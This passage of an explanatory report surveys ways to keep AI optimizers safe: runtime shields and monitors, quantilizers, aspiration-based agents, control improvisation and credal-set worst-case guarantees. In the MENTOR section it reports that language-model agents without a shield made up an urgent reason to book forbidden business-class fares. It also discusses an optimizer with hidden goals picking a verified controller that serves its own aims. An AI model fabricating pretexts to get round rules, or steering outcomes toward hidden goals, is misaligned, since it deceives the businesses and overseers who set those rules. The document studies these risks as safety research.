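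Proving a backup safe is difficult when the machine's dynamics are complicated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for that proof. At each moment:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller produces a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere the system can remain safely for ever.
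3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the dynamics or the sensors are uncertain, it computes every state the plan might reach.
4. If the plan passes, the system carries out the first command and the monitor stores the rest. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

The proof of safety is a short induction. The system starts with a stored safe plan, and the monitor only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, so there is always one to follow. This holds however often the two controllers are wrong, so engineers have to trust only the monitor, the model it uses and the first plan.

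Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 fighters that start around a circle and fly straight at its centre. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from an existing collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When the networks alone handled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor added and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also got through safely, in a roundabout-like manoeuvre that nobody had programmed.

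### Shields for language-model agents

A language-model agent that books travel or orders equipment acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield for agents that must follow a written company manual. A language model translates the manual into formal rules about the order of calls and what each call may contain. An algorithm uses the rules about order to work out which calls would make compliance impossible, much as in the transformer example. During a task, another language model turns the user's request and the tools' replies into facts, and an ordinary program then checks each proposed call against the rules.

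In one example, the manual permits business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seats left. Agents without a shield often made up an urgent reason. The shield takes the reason from the original request, so a made-up reason has no effect.

When the shield only blocked a forbidden call, agents tended to repeat it, so the shield also suggests a permitted next step. Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. On retail tasks, the shield raised this share from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 23% to 26% for Haiku 4.5. On banking tasks, it raised the share for Llama 3.1 from 0% to 76%. The shield is therefore far from guaranteeing that agents complete their tasks correctly. These figures don't measure how often it let something unsafe through, because an attempt can fail when the agent leaves the task unfinished as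 well as when it breaks a rule.

The two translations are the weakest parts of the system. Nobody has proved that the formal rules match the manual, and the model that turns text into facts can make mistakes. The shield also covers only tool calls, so an agent could still mislead a customer in conversation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions more generally that a shield needs a model of the environment and a specification that a program can check, and that language-model agents typically have neither. It recommends shields for hazards that people can specify in advance, such as irreversible tool calls and actions that exceed an agent's permissions.

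One such hazard is information going where it shouldn't. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves, with the proof assistant Lean, a limit on how information can flow through any program written in it. The result covers agents that write and run their own code, so it is close to the ideal of an unrestricted optimizer inside a fixed guarantee, but it addresses only one kind of harm. Like most such results, it also doesn't cover what an observer could infer from whether a program finishes.

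### Why the optimizer's motives drop out

The proofs for the classical shield and for black-box Simplex don't depend on what the controller is trying to achieve, so they hold even if it is careless or malicious. For anyone worried that an advanced AI might have hidden goals, this is the approach's main advantage, because researchers can't yet read a model's goals reliably and the proofs don't require them to.

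SAT solvers are a familiar precedent. They search for values that make a logical formula true, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which variable to try first. A good heuristic can make an otherwise infeasible search quick, but nobody has to rely on it for correctness. Anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting the values into the formula, and when a solver reports that there is no solution, it can supply a proof for a simple program to check.

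Frontier models have a similar role in Dalrymple's first thesis for the ARIA programme. They search for proofs, and a formally verified checker determines whether each one is valid. A misaligned model could waste a lot of computing time, but a sound checker would reject any invalid proof it produced.

But the precedent is exact only for questions with a single right answer. If a formula has many solutions, the heuristic also determines which one comes out. Similarly, thousands of controllers may pass the verifier, and an optimizer with aims of its own could return whichever one served those aims, along with a valid proof.

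A defender of maximizing can argue that a performance bar lets an untrusted search choose among more controllers, a choice that the uniqueness requirement in ARIA's 2025 call would remove. This argument against satisficing is stronger than the financial one, but it needs a proof that the returned controller is the best, and showing that a learner has stopped improving is not enough. Without that proof, the optimizer's goals still influence which controller people deploy.

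### What a shield needs, and where the optimizer ends up

A shield needs a safe fallback. A car can pull over, a drone can land, and the F-16s in Mehmood and colleagues' test began with a plan to circle indefinitely. A power grid can't safely stop, because shutting it down causes a blackout. Its natural backup is the human operators' cautious schedule, which keeps spare plants running at part load. Keeping that backup available means paying for some of those plants all the time, which reduces the savings expected from the AI controller.

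Looking far enough ahead to protect the retreat can also take a lot of computation. When Yang and colleagues extended their PAC-MAN shield from one step of lookahead to three, violations fell by about 30%. A fourth step would have made the logical circuit 45 times larger, and evaluating it took 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that specifying several steps exactly may be cumbersome for people.

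The shield also protects only against the hazards in its model. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the environment ever does something that the model rules out, the algorithm counts the game as won, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. A bad model can even increase violations. In Yang and colleagues' car-racing game, a yes-or-no shield with perfect sensors led to 18% more violations than no shield, because the sensors detected where the grass was but not the car's momentum.

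Optimizers tend to end up close to the safety limit, whether or not they seek out such gaps. Where a safety rule reduces performance, the best permitted controller usually lies right on the boundary. When Mehmood and colleagues ran four aircraft on the collision-avoidance networks alone, the closest pair stayed 5,342 feet apart. Under black-box Simplex, the closest pair came within 1,600 feet of each other, and with fifteen aircraft within 1,500.5 feet, half a foot more than the minimum. This follows from the design, in which the monitor intervenes only when it must.

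Heck and colleagues' drone had similar results. Behind the shield built from its own recorded choices, the version trained only for reward ran risks of 1.0%, 5.0% and 20.0% under limits of 1%, 5% and 20% respectively. A version trained to prefer safe choices ran a risk of only 1.1% under the 5% limit. Both versions stayed within the limit, so verification does not distinguish between them.

Using all of a limit is good engineering if the limit is in the right place, but half a foot leaves very little room if it is slightly wrong. This is why control engineers often enforce a stricter limit than they need. In the transformer example, the schedule that earns £7,000 an hour keeps the transformer warm half the time. Suppose the transformer is old and its insulation deteriorates even when it is merely warm, which the model doesn't include. The £6,000 schedule would expose it to that damage a third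 of the time, and a constant light load wouldn't expose it at all.

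## The case for satisficing and randomized controllers

A verifier can reject a plan only for reasons that appear in its world model. Whatever the modellers left out still differs from plan to plan, and a search for the highest score isn't neutral about those differences. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the value of an action a into two parts:

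U*(a) = U(a) + I(a).

U is the score the designers wrote down, and I is everything else they care about. In the earlier example of 10,000 dispatch plans, U measures the savings from cheap wind power and I includes the ruined transformer. An optimizer can choose one of the ten harmful plans just by being good at finding high scores, without bad intentions or any knowledge that U leaves out I. A stronger search therefore makes the damage more likely.

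Supporters of restraint agree that engineers should add the insulation to the model and close every other gap they know about. They are concerned with the gaps that remain at deployment, which no extra constraint can target because nobody has listed them. They want a safeguard that works whatever the missing harm turns out to be.

### A bound on harms that nobody modelled

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which samples at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution, is a safeguard of this kind. Let D(a) be the probability that the base distribution gives to plan a, and let c(a) be the cost of any harm that the model omits, which is zero or more. The proof has two steps:

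1. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction q and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. It therefore chooses plan a with probability Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q.

Sampling from the top fraction q of plans in the base distribution D multiplies the expected unmodelled cost by at most 1/q. In MIRI's examples, sampling from the top 10% multiplies it by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% by at most 100. The proof holds whatever the harm is and whether or not anyone knows about it. A maximizer has no such bound, because it chooses one plan with certainty, and D may give that plan a tiny probability.

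For the dispatch plans, let the base distribution give all 10,000 the same probability.

| Choice among the 10,000 plans | Chance of ruining the transformer |
|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0.1% |
| At random from the best 2,000 (q = 0.2) | 0.5% |
| At random from the best 100 (q = 0.01) | 10% |
| The highest scorer | 100% |

The quantilizer's risk equals the bound in both cases, because the ten harmful plans are the ones that score best and no cut-off removes them. The quantilizer gives up some performance, since an average plan from the best 2,000 saves less than the best one. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score among all rules that never multiply a plan's base probability by more than 1/q.

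Designers can also use the bound to set q. If the base distribution causes unmodelled harm with probability r, and people will tolerate a probability of at most t, then q should be at least r/t. With r at 0.1% and t at 0.5%, q should be at least 0.2. But q can't exceed 1, so the bound can never guarantee less unmodelled harm than ordinary practice causes. If operators' usual plans cause such a failure once in 1,000 weeks, no choice of q guarantees a rate of one in 10,000 weeks.

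Verification increases the probability multiplier for the plans that remain. Suppose that only a share s of ordinary plans pass the verifier and the quantilizer samples from those. Passing plans become 1/s times as likely, and quantilizing multiplies the probability of the plans it keeps by another 1/q, for a total of 1/(s·q). If q is 0.2, the total multiplier is 10 when half of plans pass and 500 when 1% pass. A very strict verifier removes the harms in its model but also restricts the quantilizer to unusual plans, for which ordinary practice is a weaker guide to the remaining harms.

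The derivation also assumes that c is never negative, meaning that the model omits harms but no benefits. Suppose operators habitually keep a spare line energized, which often saves a hospital from losing power, and the model omits this benefit. Ordinary practice then has a good average record because hidden benefits offset hidden harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

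Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the explicit reward differed from the real aim:

- A car in a valley had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. The optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The optimizer leaned until it fell over.
- A pinball player had to score without trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimizer trapped it there.

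The quantilizers learned from human play, with between 380 and 3,835 recorded games per task, and all did better than the optimizers by the real measure. Sampling from the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation of the same people for the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The experiments support the claim that quantilizing avoids an optimizer's worst mistakes, but they give much less reason to expect it to outperform the people it copies. They are also a rough test of the theory, because they used small neural networks that only approximate a quantilizer.

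### Why a performance bar is not enough

A satisficer doesn't inherit the bound just by having a bar. Put the bar at the score of the 2,000th-best plan, so that 2,000 plans clear it. Each of the following rules returns a plan that is good enough:

| Rule for choosing a plan above the bar | Chance of ruining the transformer |
|---|---|
| Search from the highest score downwards and return the first plan | 100% |
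| Return the first proposal of a trained planner that favors the harmful ten 60% of the time | 60% |
| Draw from all 10,000 at random until a plan clears the bar | 0.5% |

The bar is the same throughout, but the risk depends on how the search reaches it. Suppose a rule returns plan a with probability S(a). The rule can then multiply hidden harm by up to the largest value of S(a)/D(a). Here that factor is 10,000 for searching downwards from the top, the same as for maximizing.

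*When to use quantilization* shows that the problem extends to rules that maximize a mixture of the score and a bonus for resembling ordinary behavior. Even with this bonus, the rules tend to select one fixed action, which might carry an unlimited hidden loss. The problem is worst when actions vary continuously, as a power plant's output does, because any exact setting then has zero probability under the base distribution.

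The last rule in the table is equivalent to a quantilizer. Drawing from the base distribution until a sample meets the threshold gives the same result as sampling from the fraction that meets it, with q equal to that fraction. Designers can therefore get a satisficer with a proven bound by searching with blind sampling. They could use the public random numbers from the first ARIA thesis for the draws.

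Blind sampling takes 1/q draws on average to find a good plan, which is impractical if only one plan in a billion is good. A faster way of drawing from the same distribution wouldn't make the guarantee useful, because the bound would still allow a billionfold increase in hidden harm. Developers who need a clever search to find any acceptable plan can no longer learn much about hidden harm from ordinary practice.

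### Where the base distribution comes from

Every figure so far depends on D. An introductory article, *Explained simply quantilizers*, argues that a random choice will rarely be extreme because there are many mild actions and very few extreme ones. Whether this is true depends on how one counts actions. Suppose the planning software lists each of the ten harmful plans in 1,000 versions, which differ only in when a small battery charges, and lists every other plan once. The physical options haven't changed, but 10,000 of the 19,990 entries are now harmful. A uniform draw from the whole list ruins the transformer half the time, and a draw from the best fifth does so every time.

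Records of what human operators did are a better source, because they also show what went wrong. If operators have run a grid for decades with few unexplained failures, that is direct evidence that E_D[c] is small. But it is evidence only for the conditions in which they worked, and provides little support for a grid that has just added a million electric vehicles. Developers also have only a sample of past choices, so they must fit a statistical model to it before they can draw new ones. The bound does not cover errors in that model.

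*When to use quantilization* describes when quantilization would be worth using. Doing modestly better than people should be enough, and people should have put everything important into either the score or their own behavior. The AI system must not reduce large benefits that nobody noticed, and the score must rise steeply enough above ordinary practice to justify departing from it. Dispatch fits these conditions fairly well, since operators have long records and saving a few percent is worth a lot of money. A task with no human precedent, such as running a new kind of reactor, fits them badly.

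### Long runs and rare plans

A 0.5% risk is small for one week, but if the utility draws a new plan every week from the best 2,000, the chance of ruining a transformer at least once in a year is about 23%. Drawing from all 10,000 would lower it to 5%. The utility could instead draw once and keep the same plan, which holds the total risk at 0.5%, but a bad plan would then cause damage every week until somebody noticed.

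A worse problem arises when the harm depends on a sequence of choices. Suppose that operators load the transformer heavily on one day in ten, at random, and that its insulation fails only after seven heavy days in a row. The operators have a one in 10 million chance of destroying it in any given week. Suppose a quantilizer instead chooses each day's load from the highest-scoring tenth of the operators' choices. Heavy loading scores best and makes up that entire tenth, so the quantilizer loads the transformer heavily every day and destroys it within a week. Each day's choice is at most ten times as likely as it would be under the operators, but over seven days those factors multiply to 10 million. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

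Sampling a whole week's behavior at once fixes this, because the factor of ten then applies only once and the risk is at most one in a million. But the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so ranking them all soon becomes impossible. Linear programming can do the equivalent calculation efficiently for a finite model in which the hidden cost adds up state by state, but a national grid has too many states to list.

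Randomizing can also cause harms that a maximizer would have avoided. If the ten harmful plans ranked between 1,000th and 2,000th, the maximizer would never choose one, while a draw from the best 2,000 would do so 0.5% of the time. If they were scattered at random through the ranking, both methods would carry the same 0.1% risk on average. The random draw is safer when the top-ranked plan is more likely to be harmful than the others in the fraction. With ten harmful plans among the best 2,000, designers should prefer the draw if they think there is more than a 1 in 200 chance that the winning plan ranks first because of a gap in the model. That threshold seems low for a model of anything complicated, but whether the chance exceeds it is a factual question that can't be settled from the bound.

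### Goals with an upper end

SatisfIA, the project behind *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, replaces the objective function with an *aspiration*, a range in which some quantity should fall. The project's suggested aspiration for a system that manages the climate is to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Jobst Heitzig leads the work at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

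Unlike satisficing, this approach puts an upper end on the target range of scores. A satisficer still treats more as better and merely stops early, so it can overshoot. SatisfIA rejects satisficing because it still treats an imperfect measure as a target. In the dispatch example, suppose the ten harmful plans cost about £880,000 a day. A target of £930,000 to £950,000 excludes all ten, whereas a single threshold or a random draw from the top plans would not. This works only if the gaps in the model affect just the plans with extreme scores, since a harmful plan that cost £940,000 would still be eligible.

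An agent can't wait until the end of the week to see whether it has hit its target, so it needs a way to pass the target on from step to step. For a single quantity and a single target value, the method in SatisfIA's work runs as follows:

1. Working backwards from the last step, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still reach from each state and after each action.
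2. For each available action, take the value in its range that is closest to the current target.
3. Pick one action whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. When the outcome is known, set the new target at the same relative position within the new state's range.

In one of the project's examples, an agent can buy one or two packs of three apples. If it walks, it always reaches the market in time, so its expected total is between 3 and 6 apples. If it takes public transport, it arrives in time two times in three and otherwise comes home with nothing, so its expected total is between 2 and 4.

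Suppose the target is 3. This is the midpoint of the range for public transport. If the agent takes public transport and reaches the market, its new target is therefore the midpoint of 3 and 6, which is 4.5, and it tosses a coin between buying one pack and two. Its expected total for the trip is ⅔ × 4.5 = 3. If the agent walks, 3 is the bottom of the range, so it buys one pack for certain. Both choices fulfill the aspiration, but the agent is certain to bring home three apples only if it walks.

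The guarantee therefore applies to an average, so individual outcomes can still be extreme. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent told to restore the pre-industrial average temperature, which could meet its target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The step-by-step method is meant to favor moderate actions, but it doesn't rule out such mixtures. On the grid, the agent could meet an average of £940,000 by mixing the £880,000 plans with expensive ones. To exclude the ten harmful plans, the designers would have to require every plan to fall within the range.

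*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes a convex region, such as "ten pieces of fruit, at no more than €1 each". For d quantities, the algorithm first finds d + 1 reference policies whose expected results surround a point in the region. At each step, it shifts the region and, if necessary, shrinks it to fit within what each candidate action can achieve. It then chooses at random between one freely chosen action and others that counteract its effect on the totals, giving the freely chosen action the highest probability possible.

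Some of the quantities can be probabilities of events. For example, a grid operator could ask for at least a 95% chance of staying within budget and at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout. This is the earlier design problem with a minimum performance requirement added, and here the planning algorithm supplies the guarantee. Dima and colleagues suggest that this could eventually be useful for provably safe AI. The proof assumes the model's probabilities are right, so, like any other verifier, it can't detect errors in them.

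The designers hope to use the freedom to choose actions to make the agent safer. Dima and colleagues propose several general measures of risk that don't refer to any particular harm. One is how much disorder the agent could cause from a given state if it tried, and another is how far its behavior departs from a default policy. They advise against minimizing any of these measures, because a formula for risk is another imperfect objective. Instead, they recommend that the agent choose at random, with lower-risk actions more likely. This conflicts with Dalrymple's capped score of 2023, under which the search would minimize divergence from the status quo.

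The project's own trials of simple measures give reason for caution. In one trial, an agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could pick at most six a day. A measure meant to discourage extreme targets led it to pick six on each of the first two days. A similar measure led it to do nothing for four days, so it had to pick six on each of the last two. Both measures evaluate only one step ahead, and the team now favors ones that account for later actions.

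Heitzig has two objections to plain quantilization. The practical one, from SatisfIA, is that any method that scans a large part of the policy space will become unworkable, while passing targets from step to step keeps the calculation manageable. The other is that harmful ways of reaching a goal might not be rare. If a third of the acceptable plans cause damage, a plan drawn uniformly from them will cause damage a third of the time, and only some judgment about which plans are risky can lower that rate.

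The Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple's 2022 draft, was one influence on Heitzig's switch from learning to planning with an explicit world model. The resulting design has much in common with guaranteed-safe AI. It separates the world model from the decision algorithm, which people write by hand so that they can prove things about it. The two are also compatible in practice, because people who have to approve a goal can judge a range more easily than an instruction to get as much as possible. But the SatisfIA hypotheses exclude having a single large neural network make the decisions, as most of today's capable systems do. Dima and colleagues ran their numerical experiments on small random decision trees, and it is not yet known how well the method scales to something like a grid.

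### Control improvisation

Computer scientists who build controllers from formal specifications arrived at verified randomness by another route. They wanted software that could improvise jazz: melodies that obey the rules of the style, resemble a reference tune and vary from one performance to the next. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, turned this into a general problem. Given a set I of permitted behaviors and a smaller set A of preferred ones, find a random procedure that meets three constraints:

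- *Hard constraint:* it always produces a behavior in I.
- *Soft constraint:* it produces one in A with probability at least 1 − ε.
- *Randomness:* it produces no single behavior with probability above ρ. Designers can also set a minimum probability.

If *I* is the set of plans that pass a verifier and *A* is the set that also meet a performance threshold, the solution is a verified randomized controller. This is the closest existing definition of such a controller.

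Fremont and colleagues prove that, without a minimum probability, a solution exists exactly when I contains at least 1/ρ behaviors and A contains at least (1 − ε)/ρ. Their small example uses the five three-digit binary strings without two consecutive 1s. The preferred strings are the three that differ from 001 in at most one digit. With ρ at ¼ and ε at 0, the problem has no solution, because each string can have a probability of at most ¼, so the three preferred strings can total only ¾. Allowing a non-preferred string a quarter of the time makes the problem solvable.

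For the grid, suppose that all 10,000 plans pass and 2,000 reach the bar. If every draw must reach the bar, the lowest possible ρ is 1/2,000. The ten harmful plans then have a combined probability of at most 10ρ, or 0.5%. This matches the figure for the quantilizer because capping the probability of each behavior amounts to quantilizing with a uniform base distribution. Designers can also calculate how much a lower performance requirement reduces the risk. If the utility accepts a plan below the bar one time in ten, ρ can fall to 0.9/2,000 and the maximum risk to 0.45%.

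Control improvisation shares the counting problem. A cap on each plan's probability does little if a harmful plan comes in 1,000 trivial versions. Gittis, Vin and Fremont (2022) partly address this in *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation*. They label each behavior, require variety among the labels, and replace the yes-or-no soft constraint with a limit on expected cost. If the label were the route the power takes, 1,000 ways of charging a battery would count as one. The designers would still have to guess which differences matter, but that is easier than listing every harm.

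A grid controller also has to respond to events, and a list of plans isn't enough for that. In *Reactive Control Improvisation*, Fremont and Seshia (2018) handle an environment that may be hostile. They define width as the number of safe behaviors the controller can still produce whatever an opponent does, since having many doesn't help if the opponent can block all but one. In their test, a patrol drone on a 7 × 7 map had to visit four places in 30 moves without hitting another drone. At least three-quarters of the time, it also had to avoid visiting any of them twice. The algorithm found a controller under which no course of events had a probability above 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so the drone must have had at least 450 billion ways to succeed.

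They also prove that adding the randomness requirement does not increase the computational complexity of synthesizing a correct controller, so complexity is not a reason to leave it out. The results apply to finite periods and to actions that one can list, which suits a weekly schedule better than second-by-second control of voltage. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (2021) covers environments that behave randomly as well as ones that oppose the controller, and it measures randomness by entropy instead of a cap. Entropy is an average, so the cap is more useful for bounding a rare harm.

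These researchers wanted randomness for other reasons, such as making patrols unpredictable to intruders and covering more cases in software tests. *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (2015) applies the method to household lighting. The mathematics also supports using randomness to protect against errors in the world model, although the researchers didn't develop it for that purpose.

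### An argument for limiting optimization in general

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimize. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their argument is about training, but its central step applies to any method that selects options by score.

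Contrary to a common assumption, training does not produce a model that satisfies its objective. The network can't represent the ideal solution exactly, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it reaches the optimum. The objective is also an imperfect statement of what the developers want. The measured score M therefore always differs from the true goal G by some discrepancy ξ, with M = G + ξ.

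They then ask what happens to G among the models in the top fraction α by M, as α shrinks. Selecting that fraction is the same operation as quantilizing, with the training process as the base distribution and α in place of q. The answer depends on whether G or ξ more often takes extreme values. If G does, very high scores mostly reflect real quality and further optimization helps. If ξ has the heavier tail, very high scores come mostly from error, and further selection becomes useless or, in the worst case, makes the true outcome steadily worse.

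Nobody can write G down, so nobody can measure the tail of ξ. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers can't know in advance where optimization becomes harmful. They propose leaving a margin by stopping training early or limiting the model's capacity.

The mathematical results they rely on hold for particular families of distributions. They judge it plausible that general-purpose AI falls into the harmful case, but they report no experiments of their own. Their argument also leaves a gap, because if nobody can locate the point where optimization turns harmful, nobody can tell whether a given limit is on the safe side of it. Stopping early reduces optimization pressure by an unknown amount, whereas a quantilizer with a trusted base distribution at least limits expected harm to a known multiple of the base distribution's.

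For a verified controller, the main question is whether the unmodelled loss can be arbitrarily large. Carey proves that if hidden losses are bounded but hidden gains may be unlimited, either maximizing or imitating gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer in between. This gives defenders of a free optimizer a good reply if they can limit the damage without relying on the world model. Choosing the schedule that costs £880,000 a day over one that costs £950,000 saves £490,000 a week. If insurance and a separate cut-off switch kept every unmodelled loss below £200,000 a week, the utility should take the cheaper schedule even if it caused that loss every time. If the loss might be a nationwide blackout, the saving is no longer a reason to choose that schedule.

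## The case for worst-case guarantees over a set of world models

A performance bar and a random draw both keep the same world model and change how designers choose among the controllers that pass. Supporters of worst-case guarantees would instead add more world models. If engineers doubt that a transformer is as good as new, they can add a second model in which it is old and have the verifier check every controller against both. A controller that looks safe only because one model leaves something out then fails in the other. Any controller that passes is safe under every model of the grid that the engineers took seriously, so its owners can let it pursue savings as hard as they like, without a cap or a random draw.

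Worst-case guarantees can work even if every model in the set is partly wrong. For each dangerous plan, the set needs only one model that reveals the danger, and it can be a different model for each plan. If each model independently has an even chance of omitting a given hazard, ten models will all omit it only about once in 1,000 cases. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because modellers read the same textbooks and often fit their models to the same data.

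### Credal sets and two ways to use them

Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give an example of Knightian uncertainty, where no probability is well-founded. A robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down a flight of stairs, and its map doesn't show whether the stairs are ten or fifteen feet high. A ten-foot fall breaks one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, but a fifteen-foot fall breaks ten, which the client won't.

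| Robot's choice | Payoff if one is broken | Payoff if ten are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back for new cupcakes | 0 | 0 |
| Stop and check | 5,001 | −4,999 |

If the robot considers the two heights equally likely, checking has the highest expected payoff. It should go back if it gives the higher stairs a probability of 51%, and continue if it gives the lower stairs 51%. The robot has no reason to prefer any of these probabilities, yet its decision depends on which one it adopts.

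A credal set lets the robot avoid choosing a single probability distribution. It is a set of distributions that is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it, and closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens it to a committee in which each member holds a precise opinion. The robot's committee would have a member for every probability from 0 to 1 that ten cupcakes are broken.

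Designers can apply a credal set C to performance or to safety:

- *Maximin:* choose the controller π with the highest value of min E_P[J(π)], where the minimum is over every distribution P in C.
- *Robust constraint:* accept π only if its violation probability is at most p under every P in C.

Under the maximin rule, the robot goes back because a guaranteed 0 is better than a possible −4,999 or −10,000. A grid designer could combine the two rules by first removing every controller that breaks the constraint under at least one distribution, then choosing the remaining controller with the highest guaranteed savings.

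The mixtures add no work for the verifier. A controller's expected result under a mixture lies between its results under the models being mixed, so the worst case always occurs at one of the unmixed models, and the verifier only has to check those. The work grows if the correct model can change during operation. Over a week of hourly decisions, two models allow 2¹⁶⁸ sequences, so the verifier has to calculate the worst case backwards from the last hour or search for it without checking every sequence. In the Open Agency Architecture, davidad proposes a verified simulator, sped up by AI heuristics, that looks for ways the current policy could go wrong.

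### Adding an old transformer to the model

In the earlier example of 10,000 dispatch plans, suppose the engineers add a model in which the transformer is old. The ten top-scoring plans cause a blackout under that model, so the verifier rejects them for breaking the robust constraint. The other 9,990 still pass, and a maximizer can take the best of them without risk from this hazard.

Engineers who have thought of the ageing transformer may still not know whether the transformer is old. To correct the original model and keep using it alone, they would have to estimate how likely that is. Suppose they put the probability at 1 in 20,000. The ten plans then have an average violation probability of 1 in 20,000, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000, so they pass and the maximizer picks one of them. With a credal set that contains both models, the plans fail whatever the engineers' estimate.

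The same thing happens with costs. Suppose the wind plan costs £880,000 a day, the gas plan costs £930,000, and a ruined transformer would add £5 million. Someone who minimizes expected cost will choose the wind plan if the chance that the transformer is old is below 1%. Someone who follows the maximin rule will always choose the gas plan, because its worst case is £930,000 and the wind plan's is £5.88 million.

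If the transformer is new in every model in the set, all 10,000 plans pass and the maximizer returns one of the ten, as before. The quantilizer's bound would still hold.

### Infra-Bayesian learning

A fixed credal set must be specified in advance, and a controller that operates for years should be able to improve on it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. Ordinary Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one hypothesis is exactly right, which is implausible when the physical world is far more complex than the agent. This assumption is even harder to satisfy when learners interact. If two utilities' controllers trade power and each learns the other's strategy, the strategy that does well against everything one controller considers possible may be one that the other never considered.

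An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is only a partial description. For each action, it gives a credal set of outcomes without specifying how nature chooses within the set. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use the example of a household robot. The robot can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it needs a set of distributions to describe people's behavior, partly because people react to what it did before.

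Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, turned this into a repeated game. In each of T rounds:

1. The learner picks an action.
2. An adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives the reward.

Let V* be the best reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The learner's regret over T rounds is T·V* minus its expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward approaches V* or exceeds it. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against this guaranteed value because a more demanding standard, the best action in hindsight, can make regret grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The learner can still do better than the worst case in a favorable environment, because several hypotheses may be true at once, some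 more specific than others. A learner with low regret does about as well as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees.

Learning also requires a rule for updating, which is awkward under worst-case reasoning. If an agent discards the possibilities that an observation rules out, its worst case can change and lead it to abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Infra-Bayesian updating therefore keeps track of the plan's value in the discarded possibilities. Suppose one distribution gives calm weather a probability of 90%, another gives it 10%, and the plan is worth 10 if the weather is windy. After observing calm weather, the agent evaluates a further payoff x as 0.9x + 1 under the first distribution and 0.1x + 9 under the second, so the value under the second depends much less on x.

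Regret bounds for this kind of uncertainty have improved quickly:

| Work | Setting | Growth of regret with T | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear bandits (one choice per round) | √T | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes with a finite list of states | √T, where earlier work had T^(2/3) | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak | A special case of linear bandits | √T | Yes |

These rates ignore logarithmic factors, and the regret also depends on the size of the problem. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

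The efficient algorithm comes from *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* by Kosoy and Pathak (2026), whose work ARIA partly funded. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid representing the average outcomes it has reason to expect. It plays the action that looks best assuming the worst outcome near that ellipsoid, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the results fall too far outside. It never needs to learn about outcomes that the adversary could produce but doesn't. An earlier version waited a fixed number of rounds before each update and had regret of T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reduced this to √T with a method that updates as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

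The efficient case requires that actions and outcomes each form a ball and that the constraints linking them be linear. If the actions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. In a linear model of a power grid, the limits on generators and lines make the set of actions a polytope. The problem is also hard if the outcomes form a simplex, the set of all ways to divide a total among several categories. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Particular grids may still be manageable, since NP-hardness concerns the worst instances.

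A regret bound is also a weaker guarantee than a safety certificate, because it limits only the total loss over many rounds. A controller can cause a blackout in its first week and still meet the bound by performing well later. On a grid, this sort of learning should stay within limits that a verifier has already checked.

### Why Dalrymple uses credal sets but not infra-Bayesian physicalism

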